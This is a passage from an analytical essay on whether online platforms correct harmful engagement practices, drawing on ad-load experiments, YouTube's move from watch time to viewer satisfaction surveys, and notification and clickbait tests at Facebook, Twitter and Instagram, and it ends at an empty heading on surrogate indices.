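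In 2017 a widely used American search engine ran a two-month experiment on about 3.3 million users. For half of them, it raised the quality score that an ad needed to appear among the main results. This moved 17% of the ads that would have appeared there to the side of the page, where they were less visible (Kinni, 2024, *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*). *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) found that users who kept the usual ads made 2.47% more searches than the others and clicked on 4.2% more ads. It estimates that they also brought in between 4.3% and 14.6% more revenue.

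Nobody asked these users how satisfied they were, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in their 2024 draft that the users expressed higher satisfaction. Sahni told Kinni that he and Zhang had assumed people use a product more when they like it. Extra searches can also be a sign of frustration, as with the Bing bug. But the users with more ads also started more sessions and kept searching more after the experiment ended, which frustration with the ads would not explain.

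Sahni and Zhang think the ads helped because they showed people websites that the ordinary results had missed. Search engines rank a site partly by how many other sites link to it, and even a good new site has few links, but it can buy an ad. The newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. Ads increased searching most when the ordinary results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks in the past.

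The analysis excludes frequent searchers because a coding error spoiled their random assignment, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about them. It also lasted only two months, which is short compared with Pandora's experiment.

### Similar numbers, different conclusions

The Pandora and Facebook studies measured almost the same sensitivity to ads, although Pandora's researchers stress how much a short test would have missed and those who studied Facebook stress that people react little to ads. The table leaves out LinkedIn because it did not publish the figures needed to calculate its users' sensitivity.

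| Source | Service | Ads compared | Use with more ads | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and colleagues | Pandora | 2.7 to 5.0 an hour, for 21 months | 2.1% less listening per extra hourly ad | −0.07 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Facebook | None or the usual number, for years | 9.4% less time | −0.09 |
| Goodman and colleagues | Instagram | None or the usual number, for years | 0.62 fewer minutes a day | −0.04 |
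| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook on computers | 82% fewer or the usual number, for six weeks | About 6% less time | −0.07 |
| Sahni and Zhang | Search engine | 20% more among the main results, for two months | 2.5% more searches | +0.12 |

(The last elasticity is simply 2.47 divided by 20.)

A 1% increase in ad load means something different on each service, though. Pandora's listeners heard about four ads an hour, and each one stopped the music. On Facebook, about one item in eight was an ad, so people saw dozens an hour and could scroll past each one in a moment. A single audio ad therefore reduces use far more than a single ad in a feed.

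The content an ad displaces probably matters as much as the ad's format. Someone who wants a plumber may be as happy with a plumber's ad as with an ordinary search result, but hardly anyone opens a radio app to hear ads. Ad quality helps explain why LinkedIn and Google got different results. LinkedIn changed the number of ads and held their quality constant, whereas Google's cut in mobile ads also raised their average quality. The Facebook extension's 13% loss from badly matched ads makes it more likely that Google gained mainly by removing bad ads.

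None of these experiments varied the alternatives open to users, so the effect of those alternatives is harder to assess. Sahni and Zhang found that people who had earlier looked for a rival search engine responded more strongly than the average user, as expected if they can switch easily. On Facebook, hiding ads did not measurably draw time away from YouTube, X or Reddit. Goodman and colleagues paid people to use Facebook less and tracked where the time went. About 39% of that time went to activities away from the phone, and only 6% to Instagram and Snapchat. Facebook users who are tired of ads can stop using their phones, but they may not see any other app as a replacement.

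Facebook also adjusts how many ads it shows each person. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated which users would react most to ads and found that ads already made up a smaller share of these users' feeds, by almost two percentage points. This makes the average user look more tolerant of ads than they would if Facebook showed everyone the same number.

### Why low sensitivity weakens the self-correction claim

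If every ad earns the same amount, adding ads raises revenue as long as a 1% increase in ads reduces use by less than 1%. In all the experiments where ads reduced use, a 1% increase reduced it by less than 0.1%. A platform with an elasticity of −0.07 could double its ads and lose perhaps 7% of its use, if the relationship stayed linear that far. Its users would be worse off, but even if the platform measured that harm correctly, it would have no financial reason to reverse the increase.

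Platforms do limit how many ads they show, and Goodman and colleagues look for the reasons mainly in factors other than individual users' tolerance for ads. When a platform offers more ad space, the price of each ad tends to fall. People also use Facebook to interact with each other, so if ads make everyone post and read a little less, the service becomes less interesting for all of them. The no-ads holdout can't measure this effect because nearly all of its members' friends see ads. Google had another reason to limit ads, which was that users learn to ignore them, an effect known as ads blindness.

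On some services, enough users may leave to make a company pull back. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely hurt in the long run. One exception they named was "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then lowers it as players quit. The paper gives no public data for that case. The participants also warned that when engagement and revenue move in opposite directions, short-run revenue may be a poor guide to long-run revenue.

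The two analyses of Facebook's holdout disagree about how much the ads hurt people. Goodman and colleagues used their payment experiment to estimate that the ads reduce use as much as a charge of $0.70 a day would, which is 17% of what an ad-free Facebook would be worth to people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who measured Facebook's monetary value to users directly, could rule out a loss of much more than 10% for the median user.

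The 17% figure depends on the assumption that people spend less time on Facebook because they dislike the ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that an ad may instead send someone to another website, perhaps to buy something they wanted. That person spends less time on Facebook but may be no worse off. The researchers did not track what people did with that time, so they could not tell how often this happens.

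## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to viewer ratings

The ad experiments varied the ads around songs, posts and search results, but YouTube has several times changed how it picks the content itself. Its recommendations first favored videos that people clicked on, then videos they watched for a long time, and later videos they said they had enjoyed. Each time, its engineers had decided that the old target rewarded videos viewers did not much like.

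YouTube's changes were to some extent self-correction. But nearly all the figures come from YouTube or its parent company, Google, and the most striking result is from a single experiment that the company has described in a few sentences.

### Clicks

When YouTube began working on recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and shared links. Its engineers then began matching videos to individual viewers, and treated a click as a sign that the viewer wanted to watch the video.

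YouTube's 2021 blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, explains how the company came to doubt clicks as a measure in 2011. Goodrow imagines someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. One video's title and thumbnail suggest footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video is another fan talking, and the viewer clicks through several more before finding the match itself. If YouTube counts clicks, each misleading video scores as well as the real one, and a long search scores better than one that succeeds immediately. Bing had the same problem when a bug made its results worse and the number of queries rose.

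In 2012 YouTube added watch time, meaning which videos people watched and for how long. Views immediately fell by 20%.

That drop in views is hard to interpret. A viewer who gets the real footage first clicks once instead of several times, so a fall in views is partly what YouTube should have hoped for. Longer videos also leave time for fewer views in an evening. To know whether viewers were better off, one would need to see whether they came back more often in the following months. Cunningham and colleagues write that retention rose in the long term, citing Goodrow's post, but the post reports only the drop in views and the company's belief that giving viewers more value mattered more. It gives no figure for retention and doesn't mention a control group.

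YouTube also had a financial reason to prefer watch time. It can sell more advertising slots when people watch more, as Arab News (2017) pointed out in *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users*. A click on a video that the viewer closes after five seconds is worth little to an advertiser. Since the old target hurt both the company and its viewers, it was relatively easy to abandon.

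### What watch time missed

YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company had assumed the time someone spends on a video is related, though perhaps not perfectly, to the value they get from it. As a counterexample, he described flicking through television channels late one night and ending up watching *Under Siege 2*. Asked the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. Jim McFadden, another YouTube engineer, told Arab News there was a worry that too many people considered their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials a waste.

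*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, found the same gap in more than two million cases where someone consumed an item on a commercial platform and then rated it from one to five. Items with higher ratings had a higher median completion ratio (the share of the item the person got through), so the assumption behind watch time was right on average. But people who had got through the same share of an item often rated it very differently. The platform was probably YouTube, because YouTube's engineers later based their satisfaction measure on an earlier version of this paper.

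A more serious complaint than wasted evenings was that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that people inside and outside the company held this view. A spokeswoman said YouTube had adopted watch time to reduce deceptive clickbait. Both can be true, because a video that provokes outrage can deliver what its title promises and keep people watching, unlike the clickbait in Goodrow's Wimbledon example.

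### The tabloid-video test

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on its homepages and began lowering their ranking scores without removing them from the site. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take this account from Goodrow, as quoted in the investor John Doerr's book about corporate goals, *Measure What Matters*.

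Goodrow's own post instead reports that demoting "salacious or tabloid-type content" raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits, and does not mention an early fall. The two versions are compatible if watch time first fell by 0.5% and later rose by the same amount. But one of them may be slightly wrong, since both come from Goodrow and use the same figure. Neither gives the number of viewers or a margin of error, which matters for an effect this small.

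If the longer account is right, the effect on watch time went from negative to positive within three months. That would be unusual, since Kohavi's team at Microsoft had looked for reversals among significant results and found none. An analyst relying on a two-week test would have seen only the loss of watch time and might have recommended dropping the change.

The reason watch time recovered is less clear. Viewers may have learned that the homepage was worth a look, much as Google's searchers learned to look at ads again. The recommendation software may also have become better at choosing replacements for the videos it had demoted. Creators may have made fewer tabloid videos in response, but that can't easily explain a gain over the holdout, because both groups chose from the same supply. Google's ads team had a way to separate users' learning from such changes, but neither account of the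 YouTube test mentions anything similar.

The cause of the extra watch time hardly matters to YouTube's finances, because any extra watch time creates more advertising space. The test therefore supports the first three conditions of the self-correction claim: low-grade videos eventually reduced use, the company detected this, and fixing it was profitable. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, that use tracks what people value, because the engineers judged the change by watch time, the same measure by which Goodrow's night with *Under Siege 2* had counted as a success.

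### From a star rating to a place in the ranking

In January 2017 YouTube started to use viewers' opinions more directly. According to Arab News, it was surveying nearly 10% of its users about which videos they enjoyed. One version asked people to place a video from the past week on a five-step scale that ran from "one of the best" to "one of the worst." (A spokeswoman later told Bergen and Shaw that the recommendation system had changed to "focus on satisfaction" in 2016.)

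YouTube already had buttons for liking videos and subscribing to channels, but people used them for different reasons. Goodrow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some viewers watched a few channels constantly but never subscribed because they thought it cost money, while others subscribed to show support for creators they hardly watched. After the surveys began, YouTube gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

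Goodrow's 2021 post describes a version of the survey with stars. Together with Google's research papers, it shows how an answer ends up affecting what other people see:

1. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It then asks why they gave a low rating of one or two stars, or a high rating of four or five.
2. It counts the time spent on the video as *valued watchtime* only if the rating was four or five stars. An hour that gets three stars counts for nothing, just like an hour that gets one.
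3. It trains a model on the answers to predict how any viewer would rate any video. It keeps some answers out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions.
4. It puts the predicted rating into the ranking, alongside predictions of clicks, watch time and other behavior.

Google engineers described the move to viewer ratings in a 2019 paper on choosing which video to suggest next. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as describing a neural network that predicts survey responses for use in ranking. Meta also trains models on its users' survey answers.

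Three invented videos show what each target rewards: one with a misleading title, a long compilation of clips, and a cookery tutorial. Expected minutes are the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes watched after a click. Expected valued minutes are expected minutes multiplied by the chance of a high rating.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes after a click | Chance of four or five stars | Expected minutes | Expected valued minutes |
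|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 12% | 1 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Compilation | 8% | 10 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Tutorial | 6% | 9 | 80% | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, ranking by watch time puts the compilation first, and ranking by valued watchtime puts the tutorial first.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper on YouTube's recommendations, write that most large systems combine their predictions in a hand-built formula, such as a weighted sum, rather than ranking by a single one. Suppose the score is expected minutes watched plus a weight times the chance that the viewer clicks and gives a high rating. That chance is 3.2% for the compilation (8% of 40%) and 4.8% for the tutorial.

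With a weight of 10, the compilation scores 0.80 + 0.32 = 1.12 and the tutorial 0.54 + 0.48 = 1.02, so the compilation ranks first, as it would without a survey. With a weight of 20, the scores are 1.44 and 1.50, and the tutorial ranks first. The order switches at a weight of just over 16, when YouTube treats one high rating as worth about 16 minutes of watching.

A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses survey answers even if it gives them too little weight to change the order of most recommendations. YouTube declined to tell Bergen and Shaw how it uses its metrics to rank videos. In his post, Goodrow says there is no set formula because the importance of each signal depends on the viewer. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, the system learns to give their shares less weight.

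### How far to trust a predicted rating

On the platform that Google's researchers studied, people responded to about 2% of the surveys, and only one in several thousand records of engagement came with a rating. Almost every rating used in the ranking is therefore a prediction.

Response rates also rise with the ratings people give, as Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. A model trained only on the answers will therefore tend to overestimate satisfaction with videos whose less satisfied viewers don't respond.

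Suppose 10,000 fans and 10,000 casual visitors watch a video. The fans would give it 4.8 stars on average and the visitors 3.2, so the true average is 4.0. If 3% of fans and 1% of visitors respond, YouTube gets 300 answers from fans and 100 from visitors, which average 4.4.

The researchers corrected for uneven response rates by training a second model to predict how likely each person is to respond, then weighting each answer by one divided by that probability. A fan's answer then counts as 33 answers and a visitor's as 100, which brings the average back to 4.0. In a live A/B test, ranking with the corrected predictions reduced unsatisfying experiences, and the improvement was larger among people who rarely answer surveys.

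This weighting works only as well as the second model predicts who won't respond. If two viewers look the same in the data but only the one who liked the video responds, no weight can recover the other's opinion. The researchers also capped the weights to keep a few rare answers from dominating, and accepted that this left some bias.

Even without this bias, individual predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. A model with that correlation explains about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.2 squared). Such predictions can still be useful across billions of recommendations, because they shift the overall mix toward videos that people rate highly. But they are a poor guide to whether a particular person will be glad to have watched a particular video.

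Another live test, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, provides better evidence that the predictions capture something real. They added predicted satisfaction to the software that picks candidates for recommendation, which had previously learned only from engagement. Satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased. Likes also rose significantly, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the researchers had not trained the system to change any of these. If the model had only learned some quirk of the survey, people would have had no obvious reason to press the like button more often.

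### Satisfied viewers of false videos

A person can give five stars to a video that misleads them. Goodrow told Arab News in 2017 that YouTube "would love it" if the surveys pushed down videos claiming the moon landings never happened, but said people report satisfaction with all sorts of things. If someone said such a video was among the best they had seen that week, the system would recommend it and others like it more widely.

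The story also said that YouTube's main goal was still to maximize watch time. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on the recommendations team until 2013, said that users were not asking YouTube to optimize for truth. He expected the company to leave the problem alone until public outcry grew severe or its existing tactics began to reduce watch time.

Two years later, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics. One was the total time people spend on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time," which was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive for people than keep them watching. Their anonymous sources said the metrics affected search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations. But YouTube had not yet decided how to define quality, and it would not say whether it had stopped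 using plain watch time.

Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told Bergen and Shaw that asking viewers could not settle the matter. The five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a political channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Most of the channel's audience agreed with it. Groups of viewers can also push ratings down, as when large numbers of people disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies toward creators.

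YouTube responded by letting paid evaluators' judgments override viewers'. The evaluators assess videos against written guidelines, and YouTube trains software on their decisions to assess videos across the whole site. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Viewers in the United States then spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. In his post, Goodrow doesn't report what happened to total watch time.

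Goodrow argues that demoting these videos is good for business anyway. Surveys found that most viewers do not want them, and many advertisers refuse to appear next to them, so YouTube loses ad sales when people watch them. Advertisers had boycotted the site in March 2017. Unlike the correction described in the self-correction claim, this one does not depend on viewers using YouTube less. But it protects viewers only from videos that advertisers avoid, and advertisers have little reason to avoid a dull compilation that keeps somebody up until two in the morning.

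### A formula that learns from satisfaction

YouTube has since replaced its hand-built ranking formula with one that a machine-learning system works out, first on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Wu and colleagues model a viewer who looks down a list of suggestions and, at each one, clicks, moves on to the next or leaves the page. Under these assumptions, they show, the best order ranks videos by

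score = chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

*Lift* is the satisfaction YouTube expects from the viewer's future watching if they click the video, minus what it expects if they leave the page. Two videos could have the same lift and the same 10% chance of a click. If the viewer has a 5% chance of leaving at the first video and a 20% chance at the second, the first part of the formula gives 0.67 and 0.33, so the first video scores twice as high.

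The subtraction accounts for the fact that someone who leaves one page may return later through another, such as the homepage or a search. To test its effect, the engineers ran an A/B test in which the system treated leaving as worth nothing. Satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team measuring only the watch page would have counted the change as an improvement.

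Replacing the old system with the learned formula raised YouTube's measure of satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the chance of leaving raised it by another 0.66%. Both gains are statistically significant, but the paper's phrase "long-term user satisfaction" may overstate them. The tests lasted roughly a week, and the system learns from what viewers did over the past few days, so it can't directly learn how a recommendation affects them months later. The engineers also judged the system by much the same kind of measure as they had trained it to maximize. The tests therefore show that it does this well, but not how closely the measure follows what viewers would say on reflection.

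YouTube still uses watch time. In January 2022 it told users on its recommendations page that longer watch time "suggests that you will have found a video more valuable." Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* that the company wants to know how people feel about the time they spend, and uses likes, dislikes and surveys to find out. The article adds that click rates and watch time remain important. By mid-2026 YouTube's *Recommendations* page listed viewing behavior, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys, without giving their weights, and said that outside evaluators help to judge quality. YouTube lost a court case that year about its effects on young users.

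Valued watchtime is measured in minutes, so a two-minute video on fixing a tap that earns five stars adds two minutes, while an hour-long video that earns four stars adds sixty. Asking people the next day, or about a video from the past week, gives them time to reflect, but the question is still about one video. Someone can give four stars to every video they watched in an evening and still wish they had stopped two hours earlier.

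### Telling YouTube what you don't want

Outsiders can't see the survey answers or the ranking weights, but they can test whether YouTube responds when people tell it what they don't want. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, tested this in a 2022 study of YouTube's feedback tools. Mozilla was skeptical of YouTube's statements about satisfaction and thought the company still put engagement ahead of people's well-being. In an earlier campaign, many people had told Mozilla that they kept seeing unwanted videos after following YouTube's instructions for avoiding them.

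For the new study, 22,722 volunteers shared data on almost 568 million videos that YouTube recommended to them, and 2,757 people answered a survey about how much control they felt they had. YouTube's controls for rejecting videos had only a weak effect, and people kept getting videos similar to those they had rejected. Simply Secure, a design organization that examined the same controls with Mozilla in 2021, concluded that they let people react to recommendations but gave them little chance to say in advance what they wanted.

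Mozilla's volunteers had joined a project called RegretsReporter, so they were probably less happy with YouTube than most viewers. Their survey answers are therefore a poor guide to how the average user feels. This bias matters less for the recommendation data, because a button that works should work for dissatisfied people too.

The study tested buttons that let people make requests about their own recommendations, whereas star ratings help train a model for everyone. YouTube's surveys could therefore be improving average satisfaction even if it is bad at following individual requests. Its software may fail to identify videos similar to the one a person rejected, or it may recommend them anyway because it predicts that the person will watch.

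## Fewer notifications and less clickbait: effects that reversed over time at Facebook

When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time reportedly fell for a few weeks and then rose above that of a holdout group. Facebook has seen effects change direction over much longer periods. In one experiment, sending people fewer notifications reduced their visits at first but increased them after a year. In another, removing penalties on low-quality posts such as clickbait raised activity in the first month but lowered it after two years.

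### A year with few notifications

Apps send notifications to tell people about something new, such as a friend's comment, and to bring them back to the app. Facebook's analysts tested sending people only a few notifications. They used survey ratings to pick the ones people were most likely to rate five out of five.

Five of the analysts described the test in a company blog post, "Notifications: why less is more." *Analytics at Meta* (2023), an entry on an independent blog, quotes it at length. Visits fell at first, so it seemed that Facebook had to choose between satisfied users and frequent visits. The analysts suspected this conflict was temporary, because happier users should eventually use Facebook more. They let the test run for a year, and use slowly recovered. By the end, people with few notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

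The analysts attribute the reversal to people opening Facebook more often on their own once they were interrupted less. Prompted visits drop on the first day because there are fewer prompts, but unprompted visits depend on habits and on how people feel about the app, which both change slowly.

That is plausible, but other explanations also fit. The gap between the groups could have closed because people with many notifications began to visit less, for instance after turning them off. People who got fewer notifications may also have learned that those were worth opening. And Facebook may have changed its app during the year in ways that altered the direct effect, a problem Google's ads team ran into with long tests. Counting prompted and unprompted visits separately could help narrow this down. So could giving both groups the same notifications at the end and checking whether a difference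 remained, as Google did with ads.

### Two years without the clickbait penalty

Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) describes clickbait as headlines that mislead people or deliberately leave out crucial information to make them click. According to AdExchanger, Facebook had been trying to detect it since 2014 by looking at how long people spent reading an article and how many of those who clicked then shared it. Facebook later also demoted links to websites crowded with ads, which its staff called ad farms.

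To measure the effect of such penalties, Facebook randomly assigned some users to a feed with fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that removing the clickbait and ad-farm penalties had the biggest impact. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, which is one more post a day for someone who sees 250. After two years, they were less active overall than other users.

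The first result comes from a leaked 2019 company document, and the second from *Broken Code*, a 2023 book about Facebook by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They may not refer to the same measure, since "overall activity" could mean visits, comments or time spent as well as posts seen. The comparison may also have changed, because if Facebook improved its penalties during those two years, the group was missing more of them at the end than at the start.

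The holdout probably understates the effect of dropping the clickbait penalties for everyone, because publishers would then have more reason to write clickbait. The small holdout group saw the clickbait that publishers produced while the penalties still applied to most users.

Penalizing other kinds of posts may not produce the same reversal at Facebook. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, such as those with misleading headlines, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan posts. Low-quality posts hold people's attention but eventually drive them away. Sensitive content typically increases retention, so demoting it may reduce use in the long run as well as the short run.

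The penalties haven't got rid of ad farms either. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes 340 Facebook pages, most run from Vietnam, that use AI-written news stories to draw people to websites full of ads. Of 5,894 posts aimed at Canadians, 54% were false or unsupported. Facebook has also changed how it treats low-quality news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to 40 news organizations fell by 78% over those years, with especially large drops for untrustworthy sources. When Facebook changed course in 2025, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality sources. An untrustworthy news site doesn't necessarily write clickbait, but these changes suggest that long-run retention is only one factor in how Facebook ranks posts.

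### How people come to ignore notifications

Twitter's engineers have published a more detailed account of how notifications lose their effect. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?* that software trained to maximize immediate opens will always send a notification, because even a bad one has some chance of being opened. Any harm comes later, when people turn notifications off, delete the app or learn to ignore its messages.

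The engineers looked at how many notifications in a row each user had just opened or ignored, and compared how often users opened the next one with their usual rate. People who had ignored several in a row were less likely than usual to open the next one, and people who had opened several were more likely to.

This pattern could arise even if bad notifications don't teach people to ignore good ones. For example, someone who ignores all notifications on weekdays and opens them all at weekends would produce the same pattern. The engineers therefore built several versions of a rule for sending notifications, each based on a different assumption about how much of the pattern was cause and effect.

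The rule compares the open a notification may gain now with the opens it may lose later. Suppose a notification has a 2% chance of being opened, and ignoring it makes the user 0.2 percentage points less likely to open each of the next 20 notifications. Sending it gains 0.02 opens now but loses about 0.04 later (0.98 × 20 × 0.002), so Twitter is better off not sending it.

In a 33-day A/B test, the engineers compared these rules with an existing filter that blocked notifications with a low predicted chance of being opened. They also compared the filter with a policy of sending every notification up to a daily limit. The table shows four of the six groups.

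| Policy | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Usual | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | Raised by 2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| New rule, 20% of the pattern causal | Raised by 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| New rule, 40% of the pattern causal | Usual | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

Sending 25% more notifications produced only about 6% more opens (1.25 × 0.845 = 1.056). But it produced the largest gain in daily active users, partly because anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day. A manager who looked only at daily active users would therefore have chosen to send every notification.

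The rule in the third row did better than the old filter on all three measures, so some notifications were not worth sending even within a month. The rule in the last row cut more notifications and lost users, roughly as Facebook did early in its test. Twitter's test was too short to show whether that loss would later have become a gain, as Facebook's did.

A month is also too short to learn much about people who turn notifications off. In all six groups, the number of people who could receive Twitter's notifications changed by 0.1% or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant. People rarely touch these settings, as *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) notes in a study of volunteers who spent a day without notifications. Afterwards, though, almost half of them said they would use settings such as Do Not Disturb to suppress notifications in future. If people seldom change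 a setting, those who turn notifications off may never turn them back on, and a loss too small to notice in one month can add up over a year. (People do sometimes change their minds. In an older study of email notifications, everyone turned them on again.)

Ordinary records can hide this loss or even make it look like the reverse. People who unsubscribe stop receiving notifications, so those who received few appear the most likely to unsubscribe. According to *Push Notifications*, a review of industry research, Pinterest avoided this mistake by giving each user a random weekly maximum number of notifications and comparing users by that maximum instead of by the number they received.

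Clickbait may work in a similar way. A person who clicks on a misleading headline adds to Facebook's activity figures that day but may trust the next link less. After enough disappointments, they may scroll past good articles too or open the app less often. No public evidence shows how much each of these contributed to the two-year result.

A simple calculation shows how a fast loss and a slow gain can combine into a reversal. Suppose a cut in notifications removes 1% of visits immediately, while unprompted visits gradually rise by an amount equal to 1.5% of the old total. If they follow the same kind of learning curve as Google's users, with a time constant of 180 days, then

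change in visits after t days = −1% + 1.5% × (1 − exp(−t/180))

Visits are down by 0.9% after two weeks and by 0.4% after three months. They return to their old level after about 200 days and are up by 0.3% after a year. But the company needs almost 17 months to make up for the visits it lost at the beginning. If the eventual gain were 0.9% instead of 1.5%, the loss would shrink but never disappear.

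### Predicting a click or an extra visit

Instagram has found ways to send fewer notifications without an initial loss. One of them corrects a mistake companies usually make in choosing whom to notify. In 2022 Meta described its work on a daily notification that lists new stories (short-lived photo and video posts) from people a user follows. Instagram had been sending it to people who were likely to click, but many of them used Instagram heavily and would have seen the stories anyway.

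A prediction of clicks therefore doesn't tell Instagram what it gains by sending the message. The relevant quantity is

extra activity = chance the user is active if Instagram sends the message − chance the user is active if it doesn't

Two invented users illustrate the difference. Ana has a 40% chance of clicking the message, but it raises her chance of opening Instagram that day only from 95% to 96%. Ben has a 10% chance of clicking, but the message raises his chance of opening Instagram from 20% to 26%. Software that chooses recipients by predicted clicks would pick Ana, even though the message increases Ben's chance of opening Instagram by six times as much.

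Instagram cannot observe the same person on the same day both with and without a message. To estimate a message's effect, its engineers dropped half of the eligible messages at random and trained a model on what people did in each case. They then sent only the messages with the largest predicted effect. Meta says this cut the number of messages "substantially" compared with the click model, with no decline in engagement, but it gave no figures.

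This method finds messages that make little difference, but it can miss slow effects like those in Facebook's year-long test. Instagram dropped individual messages at random, so the people who got one on a given day and the people who didn't had similar histories. Any annoyance built up over previous months would be about the same in both groups, so comparing them wouldn't show it.

According to *Push Notifications*, Pinterest estimated the value of each additional message and subtracted the activity it would lose if the user unsubscribed, measured in the fifth week after unsubscribing. Pinterest cut notifications by 6–24%, while measures of engagement on the site rose 1–3%. Its most active users got fewer emails without a significant drop in activity, and occasional users got more emails and became more active.

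Facebook's software, by contrast, still seems to make at least one prediction of the older kind. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists a prediction of how likely someone is to open the app after a notification, and that likelihood is high for anyone who opens the app throughout the day. It also lists a prediction of how likely the person is to want the notification. That prediction is based partly on past clicks on the same type of notification, so habitual clicking can count as evidence that the person wants it.

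Repetition is a separate problem. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) concedes that models trained on engagement can send too much about the same people or the same part of the app. Over time this can "feel spammy" and lead people to turn notifications off. Instagram's remedy is to multiply each candidate's score by a penalty for resembling recent notifications:

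final score = relevance × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the candidate is too similar to a recent notification in one respect, such as its author, and 0 otherwise. Each w is the strength of the penalty for that similarity. Suppose a candidate has a relevance of 0.30 but repeats both the author (w = 0.4) and the type of post (w = 0.2). Its score falls to 0.30 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, so a candidate with a relevance of 0.20 that repeats neither ranks above it.

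Meta reports that this significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked on. But a higher click rate is weak evidence that people use Instagram as much as before. In Twitter's test, the rule that cut notifications by 13% raised the open rate by 14% but reduced the number of daily users.

### How often effects reverse

The Facebook results show that a reversal can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Neither blog that quotes the notification post gives a confidence interval or the size of the loss or the gain. The clickbait penalties have a reported figure for the first month but none for the second year. A 0.1% gain in visits after a year would matter much less to Facebook's managers than a 3% gain, and might be due to chance.

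It would also help to know how many other long tests Facebook ran. If a company tests 40 changes for a year each and none has a lasting effect, on average one will still show a statistically significant gain by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Analysts are more likely to write about a surprising reversal than about a loss that persisted. Kohavi's team at Microsoft looked for reversals and found none.

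Some people at Meta doubted that making users happier would make them more active. One passage that readers posted in Horwitz's *Broken Code Quotes* calls "a direct causal relationship between sentiment and engagement unlikely." Another describes a presentation arguing that people would keep using Facebook and Instagram whatever they thought of the company. This doesn't contradict the year-long test, because disliking a company is different from being tired of its notifications, but it suggests that the test's findings may not apply much beyond notifications.

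Few companies will find out, because most lack the patience to run such a test for a year, as cdoyle.me's *You have another notification you didn't want or need* points out. Companies can also reject a change because they expect it to reduce engagement. A former Instagram data scientist testified in 2026 that its leaders had not approved turning on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, by default for younger teenagers. According to SBS, he said that turning on such safety features by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

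## Predicting long-run return from surveys and other early signals

Facebook needed a year to learn that people who got fewer notifications ended up using it more. No company can wait that long for every decision. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Managers care about results over a quarter or a year, so they have to extrapolate from what users did in the first days of a test.

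Some companies make a statistical forecast of long-run return at the end of each test. Others build the forecast into their ranking software, which they train to favor posts that make people likely to come back.

### The surrogate index

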